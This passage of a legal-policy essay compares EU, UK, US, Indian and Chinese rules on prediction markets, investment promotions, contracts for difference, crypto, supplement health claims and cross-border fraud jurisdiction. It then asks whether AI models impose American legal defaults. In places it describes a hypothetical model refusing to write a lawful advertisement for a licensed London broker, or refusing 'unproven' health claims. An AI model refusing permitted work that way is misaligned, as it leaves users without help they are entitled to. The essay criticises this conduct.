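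Kalshi now faces conflicting demands from federal and state authorities in the United States. The CFTC sued Utah in October 2026 to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies, according to Vladeck. New York is seeking an order to halt the company's contracts. The CFTC has told exchanges to keep operating nationwide, but Kalshi has already stopped in several states because of court orders, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi faces New York restraining order bid after remand* (2026). Experts cited in Keely's *CFTC Access Guidance Escalates Prediction Market Battle* (2026) think the agency is mainly trying to strengthen its own authority. KALW's *California sues sports betting site Kalshi* (2026) reports that California sued in December and that its attorney general said "a sports bet by any other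 name is still gambling".

New Jersey has asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether states can regulate Kalshi's contracts. *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi Case* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a brief in which two associations of gambling regulators complain that some states can regulate a Kalshi contract while New Jersey cannot regulate the same one. A model that tried to follow "US law" on this bet would currently have to choose between at least two versions of it.

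None of the four courts had to decide whether Kalshi misleads its customers, but its slogan "legal in all 50 states" shows how a permission rule can create a deception problem. Calling the product legal is a factual claim, and in much of the country that claim is now doubtful or wrong. The FTC would expect Kalshi to have a basis for it. The EU's blacklist of unfair practices includes giving the impression that a product can legally be sold when it can't, so an advertisement for an illegal product can count as misleading there even if it never mentions the law. A model helping with a Kalshi advertisement should at least leave out the slogan, wherever the user is.

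British law shows that the line between betting and finance is partly a legislative choice. An exchange where customers bet against each other on a sports match needs a gambling licence. But a spread bet on the same match, where the payout grows with the margin of victory, comes under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator.

### Investment

Imagine the founder of a small software company posts, "We're raising $500,000. Our sales doubled last year. Message me if you'd like to invest." The claim about sales is true.

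In Britain, the founder has probably committed a crime. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone acting in the course of business to invite people to invest unless the FCA has authorised them or an authorised firm has approved the message. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Since February 2024, most authorised firms have also needed specific FCA permission to approve promotions for other businesses. There are exemptions, for example for some messages to wealthy or experienced investors, but a post that anyone can read is unlikely to qualify. The rule is partly about honesty, because the approving firm must check that the promotion is fair, clear and not misleading. But a founder who skips that step has broken the law even if the post is honest.

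American law depends less on who checks the message than on who buys the shares. A company that sells shares must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, which is too expensive for most small companies. The most widely used exemption lets them raise unlimited money privately, including from up to 35 investors who are not wealthy, as long as they don't advertise. The post is public, so it is unlawful under that exemption.

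Since 2013, another exemption has allowed public advertising if every buyer is an "accredited investor" and the company takes reasonable steps to verify this. Individuals usually qualify with an income above $200,000 a year or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. So the founder can publish the post in the United States as long as ordinary readers can't invest. Nobody has to approve the text first, though the ban on securities fraud still applies.

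A model can't supply a British approval or an American investor's bank statement, but it can remind the founder to find an authorised firm or choose an exemption before posting.

American law is stricter than British law on contracts for difference, although American financial law is usually considered more permissive. Buyers don't own the underlying asset. They gain or lose the difference between its price at the start and at the end, usually on a position larger than their deposit. Britain limits ordinary customers to five times their deposit when the asset is a company's shares, so a customer who deposits £1,000 can take a £5,000 position. If the shares fall by 10%, the customer loses £500, half of the deposit.

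When the EU's securities regulator restricted contracts for difference in 2018, it cited studies by national authorities showing that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money. Britain and the EU still allow licensed firms to sell these contracts if the firms limit leverage, ensure that customers can't lose more than the money in their accounts, and prominently warn what percentage of their own retail accounts lose money. An advertisement can therefore be lawful even when it states that most customers lose money.

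American firms generally can't sell contracts for difference to ordinary customers. The main reason, as the Ninth Circuit explains in the Kalshi case, is that only an "eligible contract participant" may enter into a swap away from a registered exchange. For an individual, that usually means having more than $10 million invested. Brokers sell contracts for difference directly to customers, not on an exchange, so the ban covers them. Securities law similarly restricts contracts on individual shares. If the Third Circuit is right, someone in New Jersey with $10 can trade a contract on a football match but not a contract for difference on the price of oil.

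The American rule has little to do with deception, because the European warning is already very candid. The rule reflects a judgement that informed consent isn't enough, or that this kind of trading belongs on an exchange. Britain has made the opposite judgement about these contracts, but not about all similar ones. The FCA bans firms from selling retail customers binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, and a Kalshi contract on a share index would closely resemble one.

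The contrast is even sharper for crypto assets such as Bitcoin. In 2021, China's central bank and other authorities declared that doing business in virtual currencies was an illegal financial activity, even for overseas exchanges that serve people in China over the internet. Chinese authorities renewed the ban in February 2026. Owning Bitcoin is not in itself a crime there, but nobody can get a licence to run or promote an exchange.

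The EU licenses the same business. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them, and the last transitional period for unlicensed firms ended in July 2026. Marketing has to be fair, clear and not misleading. Regulators do not approve most crypto offerings in advance, and anyone marketing a new token has to say so. Advertising a licensed exchange truthfully is therefore lawful in Paris but part of an illegal financial activity in Shanghai, although promising that Bitcoin will double by Christmas would be a problem in both cities.

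### Who has to prove a health claim?

Suppose the supplement company from the recruiting example sells glucosamine, a substance found in cartilage, and a seller asks a model to add the claim "supports joint health" to a post. Nobody involved thinks the claim is false, and the seller takes the product every day and believes it works.

The EU forbids health claims about foods, including food supplements, unless they appear on an official list. Member states submitted about 44,000 claims, which the authorities merged into around 4,600. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science, and the European Commission then decides with the member states. The EU's register now contains roughly 260 authorised claims and around 2,000 refused ones.

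The 2,000 rejected claims were not necessarily false. EFSA found many too vague to test, or could not tell exactly which substance a company meant. For others, the studies did not show cause and effect in people like the intended customers. Around 2,000 more claims, mostly about plants, have been waiting since the Commission paused their assessment in 2010. In April 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled that companies can't use these unassessed claims in advertising unless a transitional rule covers them. To get on the list, a claim must be backed by proof and authorised, so even a true claim with a good study behind it can be unlawful because nobody has authorised it.

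In the United States, companies can make "structure/function" claims, which describe how a substance affects the normal structure or working of the body, without getting the claim or its evidence approved first. Since 1994, the law has required a company that makes such a claim on a supplement's label to have evidence that it is truthful. The company must also notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of first selling the product with the claim, and print a disclaimer saying that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease. There is no official list of acceptable and unacceptable structure/function claims.

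The FTC polices advertising for the same products and requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In guidance from 2022, it said that this generally means randomised, controlled trials in humans. American judges have not always accepted such a demanding standard. In a 2015 case about a probiotic sold by Bayer, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to hold the company in contempt of an earlier order for lacking the kind of trials a drug would need. The same year, an appeals court in Washington agreed that the makers of a pomegranate juice needed at least one good trial for claims about disease, but thought that requiring two went too far. So the EU and the FTC may have similar standards for good evidence. The larger difference is that in the United States the claim usually reaches the public before an official looks at the evidence.

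India bans some drug advertisements even if the drug works. The Drugs and Magic Remedies (Objectionable Advertisements) Act of 1954 forbids advertising any drug to the public as a treatment for any of 54 listed conditions, including diabetes, cancer and rheumatism. Another section of the Act bans misleading advertisements for any drug.

India licenses traditional medicine, including Ayurveda, under a separate system. A manufacturer that follows a recipe from an officially listed text, some of which are centuries old, can usually rely on the text as evidence that the remedy works. A newer combination of traditional ingredients may need published literature or a small study. From 2018, manufacturers were supposed to get approval for each advertisement for these medicines, but the government removed that requirement in July 2024. The Supreme Court suspended the removal a month later, then lifted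 the suspension in August 2025. The 1954 Act still applies to traditional medicines, so even a company with a valid Ayurvedic licence can't advertise a cure for diabetes.

### "Supports joint health" in Europe, America and India

In the EU, a seller can't say that glucosamine alone "supports joint health", because the EU has refused claims that glucosamine maintains normal joints. Even if an authority treated the phrase as a vague claim about general well-being, the seller would still have to put an authorised claim next to it.

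A well-known way around this is to add vitamin C to glucosamine tablets. The EU has authorised the claim that vitamin C contributes to normal collagen formation for the normal function of cartilage, so a company that adds enough of it can print that claim on the packet. A buyer may well attribute the benefit to the glucosamine. EU law also forbids misleading food labels, so the company could still get into trouble for encouraging that impression, even though the claim itself is authorised.

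The sentence is probably an acceptable type of claim in the United States. When the FDA wrote its rules in 2000, it gave "helps support cartilage and joint function" as an example of a permissible structure/function claim, because it refers to normal function and not to pain. The company still needs evidence, and the evidence is mixed. In a trial funded by the US government, Daniel Clegg and colleagues (2006) gave 1,583 people with arthritis of the knee either glucosamine, a related supplement called chondroitin, both, a painkiller or a placebo. After 24 weeks, pain had fallen by at least 20% for 64% of those on glucosamine and 60% of those on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who started with moderate to severe pain, 79% of those on both supplements improved that much, compared with 54% of those on the placebo, but that subgroup was small.

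In India, the rules for health claims depend on the type of product. For a food supplement, food regulations require scientific support for the claim but generally don't require advance approval, except for some claims about reducing the risk of disease. For an Ayurvedic medicine based on a classical recipe, the listed texts may be enough to support the claim.

| Wording in a public advertisement | EU | United States | India |
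|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports joint health", for glucosamine alone | Unlawful, because the EU has refused the underlying claim | Allowed with adequate evidence | Allowed for a food supplement with scientific support |
| "Vitamin C contributes to normal collagen formation for the normal function of cartilage" | Authorised if the product contains enough vitamin C | Allowed with adequate evidence | Allowed with scientific support |
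| "Treats rheumatism" | Unlawful for a food supplement; possible for a licensed non-prescription medicine | Unlawful for a supplement; possible for an approved drug | Unlawful for any drug advertised to the public |

The countries mostly agree about supplements in the last row, because all of them regulate claims to cure a disease under medicines law. The sentence about joint health is harder, and not only because a licence is missing. Trials like Clegg's recruited people who already had arthritis, and EFSA gives such trials little weight for food claims because damaged joints may respond differently from healthy ones. This is scientifically reasonable, but it makes the claim very difficult to prove, since a trial in healthy people might have to run for years before anyone's cartilage changed. Several European countries have licensed glucosamine as a medicine for arthritis symptoms, so a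 pharmacist there can sell it for a condition that a supplement seller is not allowed to mention.

Like India, the EU accepts tradition as evidence for some medicines. Companies can register traditional herbal medicines there after 30 years of use, normally including 15 within the EU, if they are safe and their effects are plausible. For example, devil's claw, a southern African plant, is accepted for minor joint pain. The company doesn't need a clinical trial to show that it works, but must state on the packet that the use is based on tradition. The EU therefore applies a stricter standard of proof to foods than to some medicines. The United States has no equivalent registration scheme.

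Differences over health claims are more fundamental than those over betting and crypto. Chinese and European regulators could agree on every fact about a crypto exchange and still disagree about whether to license it. Honest experts can read the same glucosamine trials and disagree about whether the claim is proven, partly because they disagree about whether it is worse to reject a true claim or accept a false one. When the EU refuses a claim, it may keep true and useful information from the public. Under the American system, a product with a worthless claim can stay on sale until somebody investigates. Relying on old texts may preserve old errors.

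A model that refuses to write "unproven" health claims has adopted somebody's standard of proof. It can reduce this problem by keeping to facts that don't depend on the standard. If the tablets contain the stated amount, "Each daily dose contains 1,500 mg of glucosamine" would be acceptable in far more places than "supports joint health", though the seller may find it less persuasive.

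## Which country's law would courts and regulators apply to a cross-border promotion?

If a promotion misleads consumers, courts and regulators will most often apply the law of the country where those consumers are. The countries where someone wrote the promotion, sent it or received the money can often apply their own laws too. Criminal courts and regulators enforce their own country's law, so they only have to decide whether it covers what happened, but a civil court may decide a case under foreign law.

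Suppose a freelance copywriter in Mexico uses a chatbot to draft emails for a supplement company in Texas, which will send them to consumers in Spain. The emails advertise glucosamine tablets and include the line "Nine in ten customers were free of joint pain within a month". The copywriter and the company both know that nobody has counted how many customers this is true of.

### Each country prosecutes under its own law

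US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and the Supreme Court quoted him in *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005). A prosecutor in Spain or the United States therefore can't charge the Texas company with a crime under the other country's law, whether that is *estafa*, the Spanish crime of fraud, or American wire fraud.

This doesn't prevent overlap, because each country decides for itself how far its own law extends. According to a 2025 article in GPSolo, an American Bar Association magazine, countries generally accept that they can't send police into each other's territory, but they have not accepted any meaningful geographical limit on what their laws may cover. Courts and scholars often suggest that a country should regulate foreign conduct only if it has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. The article's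 author thinks this principle rules out very little in practice. Several countries can therefore forbid the same email, even if only one or two of them could enforce their law against the sender.

### How far American fraud law extends

American courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only within the United States. *US courts retreat from applying major federal statutes to extraterritorial activity*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes a two-step test. The court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", roughly what Congress was trying to regulate or protect, and checks whether that part of the case took place in the United States.

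A lot depends on what the court treats as the law's focus. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia alleged that a mortgage company it owned in Florida had exaggerated the value of its assets, so much of the alleged deception happened in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the main American ban on securities fraud focuses on purchases and sales, regardless of where the deception occurred. The ban covered only securities listed on American exchanges and purchases or sales of other securities made in the United States, so the investors lost.

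Congress changed part of this within a month. According to a commentary on the case, *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, Congress let the US government and the SEC sue over foreign transactions but did not give private investors the same right. The SEC later used the new provision against Traffic Monsoon, a business run from Utah that sold advertising packages in what the agency called a Ponzi scheme. About 90% of the buyers lived outside the United States, but in 2019 an appeals court let the case continue because the founder had taken significant steps in Utah. The SEC may therefore be able to sue under American law over a lie when its victims cannot.

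Criminal statutes are a partial exception to the presumption. Clopton (2011) traces the exception to *United States v. Bowman* (1922), a case about a plot to charge a shipping company owned by the US government for 1,000 tons of fuel oil while delivering 600. But the court in *Bowman* said that criminal statutes normally cover "frauds of all kinds" against private individuals only if the frauds take place on American territory. A prosecutor who wanted to charge the supplement company would therefore do better to show that its fraud took place in Texas.

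*Pasquantino* makes it fairly easy for American courts to apply American fraud law to a scheme run from the United States against a foreign victim. Carl and David Pasquantino, while in New York, ordered liquor by telephone from discount stores in Maryland and had drivers hide it from Canadian customs. The Canadian taxes they avoided were about twice the price of the liquor. They argued that American courts don't collect other countries' taxes. Justice Thomas admitted that the prosecution "may seem an odd use of the Federal Government's resources", but replied that the United States was punishing a crime under its own law, the use of American telephone lines for a fraud, and that the offence was complete once they had carried out the scheme inside the country.

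The trial court had to consider Canadian tax law to establish that the smugglers owed Canada money. Foreign law can therefore be one of the facts in a criminal trial, while the court's own law still defines the crime. Justice Ginsburg, one of four dissenters, thought the majority had effectively applied the statute abroad. But even she accepted that prosecuting someone for using American wires to defraud foreign individuals or companies is an ordinary domestic case. A prosecution over the emails from Texas would be that kind of case.

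The FTC can also protect foreign consumers. Under a 2006 amendment, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, its ban on deceptive practices covers practices in foreign commerce that are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States or that "involve material conduct occurring within the United States". "Material" here describes how important the American conduct is, not whether a false statement could affect a buyer's decision. Sending thousands of deceptive emails from Texas should qualify even if every customer is Spanish. The amendment also allows the FTC to seek restitution for foreign victims.

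In a report to Congress, the FTC (2023) likewise describes the amendment as covering American businesses whose conduct affects foreign consumers. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, gives the example of IM Mastery Academy, which the agency accuses of running an investment training and business venture scam that took in over a billion dollars from consumers around the world.

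The amendment expires on September 30, 2027 unless Congress renews it. Miller (2026) reports in *Cross-border fraud crackdown an ongoing priority, FTC tells Congress* that the agency asked again in February to make it permanent. If it lapses, the FTC would still have some older authority. In 1944, an appeals court upheld an FTC order against a Chicago correspondence school that misled students in Latin America, but it did so to protect the school's competitors, not the students.

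### England needs only one event

English courts used to decide jurisdiction by where the last essential part of a crime happened. Crown Prosecution Service guidance cites a 2004 decision holding that neither the "final act" nor the "gist" of the offence has to occur in England or Wales.

The Criminal Justice Act 1993 is more specific about fraud. Under its *Part I Jurisdiction* (2020), a person can be guilty if any "relevant event" occurred in England or Wales. A relevant event is normally something the prosecution has to prove. For the main fraud offence, Parliament also included any actual gain by the defendant or loss to the victim, although the prosecution doesn't have to prove either. Suppose the Texas company collected its Spanish customers' payments in a London bank account. An English prosecutor could argue that the gain occurred in England, although nobody there wrote, sent or read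 the emails.

In *R v Pogmore*, a blackmail case, the defence argued that the crime was complete when the defendant sent an email to England from abroad, so nothing relevant had happened in England. That argument is hard to reconcile with section 4 of the 1993 Act, which treats a message sent from elsewhere to a place in England as a communication in England.

England does consider foreign law in one situation. Under the amendments in *Part I Jurisdiction*, someone who attempts a fraud from England can be guilty even if English courts could not have tried the completed fraud, but only if the plan is also criminal under the law of a place where the person meant to carry it out. Courts assume that it is unless the defence objects.

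Britain's rule requiring permission for investment promotions depends on the audience instead. The ban in section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act covers a message from abroad only if it is capable of having an effect in the UK. The ban could still cover a post from Texas by the software founder in the earlier example if people in Britain were able to invest.

### Civil courts can apply another country's law

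Courts in the European Union choose the law for most civil wrongs under the 2007 Rome II regulation. In unfair competition cases, which include misleading advertising, they apply the law of the country where competition or the collective interests of consumers "are, or are likely to be, affected" (article 6).

For the glucosamine emails, that country is Spain. A Spanish consumer association could sue to stop them before anyone had bought a tablet, because a likely effect is enough. If the company also sent the emails to Portugal, Portuguese law would apply to their effects there. The parties can't avoid article 6 by agreeing on another law.

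The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to Amazon's Luxembourg company in 2016. The company had sold goods to consumers in Austria on terms that chose Luxembourg law, and an Austrian consumer association sued to stop it from using those terms. The court held that under article 6, the law of the country where the affected consumers lived governed the association's claim. It also held that the choice-of-law clause was unfair if it gave consumers the impression that only Luxembourg law applied.

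That impression would have been wrong because of a separate regulation on contracts, Rome I. If a business operates in a consumer's home country or directs its activities there, that country's law normally governs the contract. The parties can choose another law, but the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of the home country. The supplement company could choose Texas law in its terms, and that law might settle a dispute over late delivery, but a Spanish buyer would keep any mandatory right under Spanish law to cancel the purchase. According to the *GPSolo* article, courts in most countries accept choice-of-law clauses, but a company can't use one to escape consumer-protection or criminal law.

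A company doesn't direct business to Spain just by having a web page that people there can open. In 2010, the Court of Justice listed better evidence, such as using a foreign language or currency, giving an international dialling code, or mentioning customers abroad. But a Texas company's page in Spanish may well be for people in Texas, where millions speak Spanish. Emails that quote prices in euros and go to addresses the company knows are in Spain are much clearer evidence that it is directing business there.

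People who answer the recruiting post from the earlier example may have less protection under Rome I than people who buy tablets. In 1997, the Court of Justice held that a man who signed a franchise agreement to open a shop was not a consumer, even though he had not started trading. The case concerned which court could hear the dispute, but courts define consumers similarly under Rome I. A company could argue that someone who pays for a starter kit to sell supplements is also entering business. Spanish rules on pyramid schemes could still apply, because they don't depend on which law governs the contract.

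American civil courts have no national equivalent of the Rome regulations. Texas courts look for the place with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. For a false statement, they consider where the victim received it and acted on it, where the defendant made it, and where both sides live or do business. If a Spanish buyer sued for deceit in Texas, the judge might therefore apply Spanish law. But one of the parties would have to raise Spanish law and give the judge material about it. Otherwise, the judge would probably apply Texas law.

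### Online services and their home country

The EU also has a rule that favours the sender's country. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online business answers mainly to the member state where it is established, and other member states generally can't restrict its services. If the supplement company were in Ireland, Spain would often have to let Irish authorities regulate its website.

Under a 2011 Court of Justice ruling, a Spanish court can apply Spanish law to an Irish company, but it generally can't hold the company to stricter requirements than Irish law does.

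This rule has such large exceptions that it would do little to protect the glucosamine emails even if they came from Ireland. It doesn't cover obligations in consumer contracts or whether unsolicited marketing emails are allowed. The directive doesn't cover betting for money at all. A member state can also act against a particular business to fight crime or protect consumers or public health. Except in urgent cases, it must first notify the European Commission and ask the home country to act. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a country can't use this last exception to impose general rules on a whole category of services.

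The Texas company can't use the country-of-origin rule, which protects only businesses established in the EU. This restriction makes sense. Spain can trust Irish supervision to some extent because both countries must enforce the same directive on misleading practices, but Texas has made no such commitment.

### Connecting factors for an AI system

Existing law on consumer deception gives very different weights to the connecting factors that Kolt and colleagues list for AI systems. Their "deployer" is roughly what AI companies call the operator.

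| Connecting factor | Use in existing law | Weight for consumer deception |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Rome II; usually Rome I; most consumer regulators | Usually the most |
| Developer | Mainly the developer's own legal duties | Little, unless the developer takes part in the deception |
| Deployer | FTC Act and EU country-of-origin rule, if the deployer is also the seller | Considerable for its own promotions |
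| User | Criminal law of the place where the user acts | Some, especially if the user knows of the fraud |
| Place where the system operates | No settled meaning | Depends on whether it means the audience's country or the computers' |
| Servers | Occasionally American wire fraud | Very little |

The list leaves out whoever publishes what the model writes, if that isn't the user. The Texas company did not develop the chatbot, deploy it or type anything into it, but its location is the main reason American law applies to the emails. Kolt and colleagues offer their factors as examples, so they could easily add the sender. They discuss the people affected but leave them out of the summary table of options for designers, which is unfortunate because consumer law usually starts with those people.

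Server location is a poor basis for choosing the law because it has little to do with the deception. A cloud provider can answer one request from a data centre in Virginia and the next from one in Finland, and neither the copywriter nor the Spanish readers would notice. If server location determined which law applied, a dishonest company could choose a lenient law by renting servers in a country that had one. In 2012, the Court of Justice considered where an advertiser had acted when it bought a search engine keyword that was someone else's trade mark. It rejected the location of the search engine's server as too uncertain and used the advertiser's place of business. Under the E-Commerce Directive, the location of a business's equipment likewise does not determine where the business is established.

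American wire fraud law is a partial exception, since an email that passes through an American server has used American wires. But the federal appeals court in New York requires the use of those wires to be a core part of the scheme, so an email from Mexico to Spain that happened to pass through Virginia probably wouldn't be enough.

Existing law also partly answers Kolt and colleagues' question about who should choose among these factors. For human conduct, legislators mostly write the rules and courts apply or develop them, while private parties can choose the law only within limits. A developer can decide which law its model will follow, but that decision wouldn't bind a Spanish judge or protect the copywriter from prosecution. Which factor the developer should use is a separate policy question.

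Kolt and colleagues also write of determining "the applicable jurisdiction" for a given action, as if there were only one. The phrase suits a civil court, which usually needs one law for each issue in a lawsuit, but it is misleading for an email that several regulators and prosecutors could each examine under their own law.

### Mexico, Texas and Spain

The laws with a claim on the glucosamine emails are listed below.

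| Law | What ties it to the emails | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish consumer and unfair-competition law | The readers are in Spain | Yes |
| Spanish criminal law | The deception and payments take place in Spain | Probably, if readers believe the claim and lose money |
| Spanish law on marketing emails | The company directs the emails to Spain | Yes; generally unlawful without the readers' consent |
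| EU rules on food claims | The company is selling a food supplement to EU consumers | Yes; a supplement can't claim to treat joint pain |
| US wire fraud | The company sends the emails from Texas | Yes, with proof of intent to defraud |
| FTC Act | Important conduct takes place in Texas | Yes |
| Texas law | The company acts in Texas | Possibly for criminal law; less clearly for consumer law, because the customers are abroad |
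| Mexican criminal law | The copywriter works in Mexico | Possibly, if the copywriter knowingly helps a fraud |
| Mexican consumer law | The copywriter works in Mexico | Probably not, because no consumers in Mexico receive the emails |

English law might also apply if the money went through London. An AI developer in California could enforce its terms of service under the law they specify. Mexican prosecutors may have a second way to bring a case, because Mexico's Federal Criminal Code covers crimes that Mexicans commit abroad if the suspect is in Mexico, no court in the other country has given a final verdict, and the conduct is a crime in both countries.

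When an AI company forbids customers to break "applicable" law, that can mean the laws of three or more countries at once. Under the narrowest reading of Anthropic's phrase "in your jurisdiction", the copywriter would have to follow only Mexican law, although Mexico has the weakest claim of the three countries to apply its law in this case.

Several laws can apply at once without conflicting. No law in the table requires anyone to say that nine in ten customers were free of pain, so deleting the line satisfies every deception rule in the table as far as that claim is concerned. The case is harder if the company replaces the line with "supports joint health", for which it has decent evidence. American law would probably allow that claim, but EU law would still forbid it for glucosamine alone. The company could obey both by leaving the claim out, though that would mean following the stricter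 rule. A true conflict, in which one country requires what another forbids, is much rarer in advertising.

The country with the best claim to apply its law may also have the most trouble enforcing it. Spanish authorities could fine the Texas company but would have difficulty collecting if the company had no assets in Europe. The FTC has similar problems abroad. In its 2026 testimony, it called international cases difficult and expensive, partly because it may need a foreign court's help to gather evidence and many countries refuse to enforce judgments that include civil penalties. It has brought roughly 150 cross-border actions in two decades, and it now gives priority to cases against American companies that help foreign scammers.

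Cooperation between authorities helps somewhat. According to the FTC's 2023 report, the agency had shared confidential information with 43 law enforcement agencies in 20 countries since Congress passed the 2006 law. PYMNTS's *FTC Strengthens Cooperation With Latin American Partners to Fight Fraud* describes a 2023 agreement between the FTC and the consumer authorities of Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Peru. The FTC could therefore ask its Mexican counterpart to help trace the copywriter, and could act directly against the company in Texas. The Spanish buyers' best chance of getting their money back might well be an American regulator applying American law.

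## Does using US law impose American judgments on other countries?

Language models often assume US law when someone asks a legal question in English without naming a country, so people in other countries probably do receive American judgments. No published study seems to have tested whether models do this with questions about fraud or contested sales practices. If they do, they would spread American permissions as well as American prohibitions, because US law is looser than other countries' law on some promotions and stricter on others.

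### The charge

Suppose a supplement seller in Mumbai asks a chatbot, in English, to advertise a plan that pays commission on recruits' purchases. A model that assumes US law would probably write the advertisement if the recruits seem to want the products. The seller would not learn that the plan's legality in India is unclear, or that advertising it could be a crime there. The same model might refuse to write an advertisement for contracts for difference for a licensed broker in London, because American firms generally can't sell these contracts to ordinary customers, although British firms can.

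In both cases, a few companies, mostly in California, have in effect decided what counts as a scam for people who never voted on American law. Indians can vote out a government whose rules on direct selling they dislike, and the broker can lobby Parliament, but neither has comparable influence over a policy team in San Francisco. They also can't read the rule that affected them, because nobody writes down an assumption that a model picks up in training.

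The charge combines two complaints, one about company power and one about the American content of the rules. On the first, Kolt and colleagues object that AI companies' decisions about which principles to give their models are often opaque and get too little public input. This is as much a problem for a seller in Ohio as for one in Mumbai, because Americans didn't vote on Anthropic's usage policy either. The second complaint would remain even if the company published every rule and consulted its users, as long as most of the people it consulted were American.

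### Klonick, Bradford and digital colonialism

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about social media. For *The New Governors* (2018), Kate Klonick interviewed people who had written the early content rules at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. She found that American lawyers trained in the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, had overseen much of the work. The companies started from American norms and adjusted them when foreign governments and users objected. In 2006 and 2007, for example, Thailand and Turkey complained about YouTube videos that insulted the Thai king and the founder of modern Turkey. Google, which owned YouTube, blocked videos in those countries and left them up elsewhere.

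American speech law is unusually permissive, so the platforms that applied it in other countries were mostly allowing speech rather than restricting it. Google could also apply different rules in different places, because it knew roughly where each viewer was. A chatbot that drafts a post doesn't know where the post's readers will be.

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains how one place's rules can spread without anyone imposing them abroad. The EU has strict rules, regulators able to enforce them, and a market too valuable for large companies to leave. If making a separate version of a product for each market is expensive, a company may follow the EU rule everywhere. In 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumer customers worldwide.

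Bradford's mechanism spreads strict rules because a product that meets the strictest standard is usually lawful in other places too. But it can't explain why American permissions would spread, since following American rules on supplement claims doesn't help anyone sell supplements in Europe. If those permissions do spread through AI models, habit and training data are more likely causes than a company's calculation about compliance. Bradford's point about separate versions still applies: a company can fairly easily give a classifier a different written policy for each country, but it normally offers the same underlying model everywhere.

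Other critics use the language of colonialism. Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) argues that American companies' control over software, hardware and networks gives them political and economic power over countries such as South Africa. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) summarises a related complaint, that institutions in rich countries take data from communities in poorer ones, build models with it, and sell the tools back. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) uses the term "AI colonialism" and reports an experiment in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style.

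The version of this objection most relevant to fraud comes from work on legal pluralism, the study of societies where several systems of rules apply to the same people. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry for the view that laws imposed from outside fail to respect local customs and norms. Custom does affect whether people regard a tactic as hard bargaining or cheating. But colonial governments had police and prisons, while an AI company can only refuse a request or close an account. The complaint about data is a separate issue because it concerns who profits from AI, and it would be just as strong if every model applied Indian law perfectly in India.

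### How American norms could get into a model

There are at least four routes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Company lawyers and policy staff | Staff at American companies write the rules and turn them into training signals | They have American law in mind when they interpret "fraud" |
| Training data | English text dominates, and a disproportionate share comes from American contexts | Models learn American legal definitions from it |
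| Raters' instructions | Models give American answers more often after the training stage that uses human feedback | The instructions on scams follow American law |
| Hazard categories in classifiers | Developers publish lists of categories, and the lists differ | A broad category such as "fraud" has an American meaning in practice |

The training data route has the best support. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, note that only about 8% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English. They suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" may appear most often alongside American agencies and statutes. The same could be true of "pyramid scheme", given how much the FTC has published about such schemes, but nobody seems to have measured this. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that American English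 has an advantage over British English in training data, in how models split text into pieces, and in what they write. That is evidence about language, and a model that favors American spelling may still know the English law of fraud.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to respond helpfully to requests. In every model family, the tuned versions gave American answers more often. This could have happened even if human raters didn't prefer American answers, because tuned models tend to list more possible answers and often add the American one. The increase in American answers was very closely correlated with the increase in the number of answers listed (r = 0.95). Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published their full instructions to raters on scams, so we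 can only guess whether those instructions use an American definition.

Classifier categories are often too broad to belong to any one country. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, lists fraud and scams under non-violent crime without specifying which country's criminal law applies. Safety tests and classifiers can also be designed for places outside the US. *SafeLawBench* (2025) bases a safety test on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a Singaporean framework whose test prompts on hateful content follow the characteristics listed in Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act. *TWGuard* (2026) presents a safety classifier adapted to Taiwan. None of these examples shows how the big American companies' classifiers treat a recruiting post.

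Critics mention the route through company lawyers most readily, but it has the least evidence behind it. Klonick could ask the people who wrote the speech rules what they were thinking, whereas nobody appears to have asked the people who write fraud rules at AI companies.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh tested the default most directly. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, leaving out anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt in English and Chinese, with three system prompts, to four American and three Chinese models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's institutions each of the 2,520 responses mainly used.

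Without a system prompt, the American models used a US framework for 29% of the English prompts, and the Chinese models for 16%. Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general. When the system prompt required a single answer, the US share across all seven models rose to 74.5%. Under the same instruction, 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts used China's framework.

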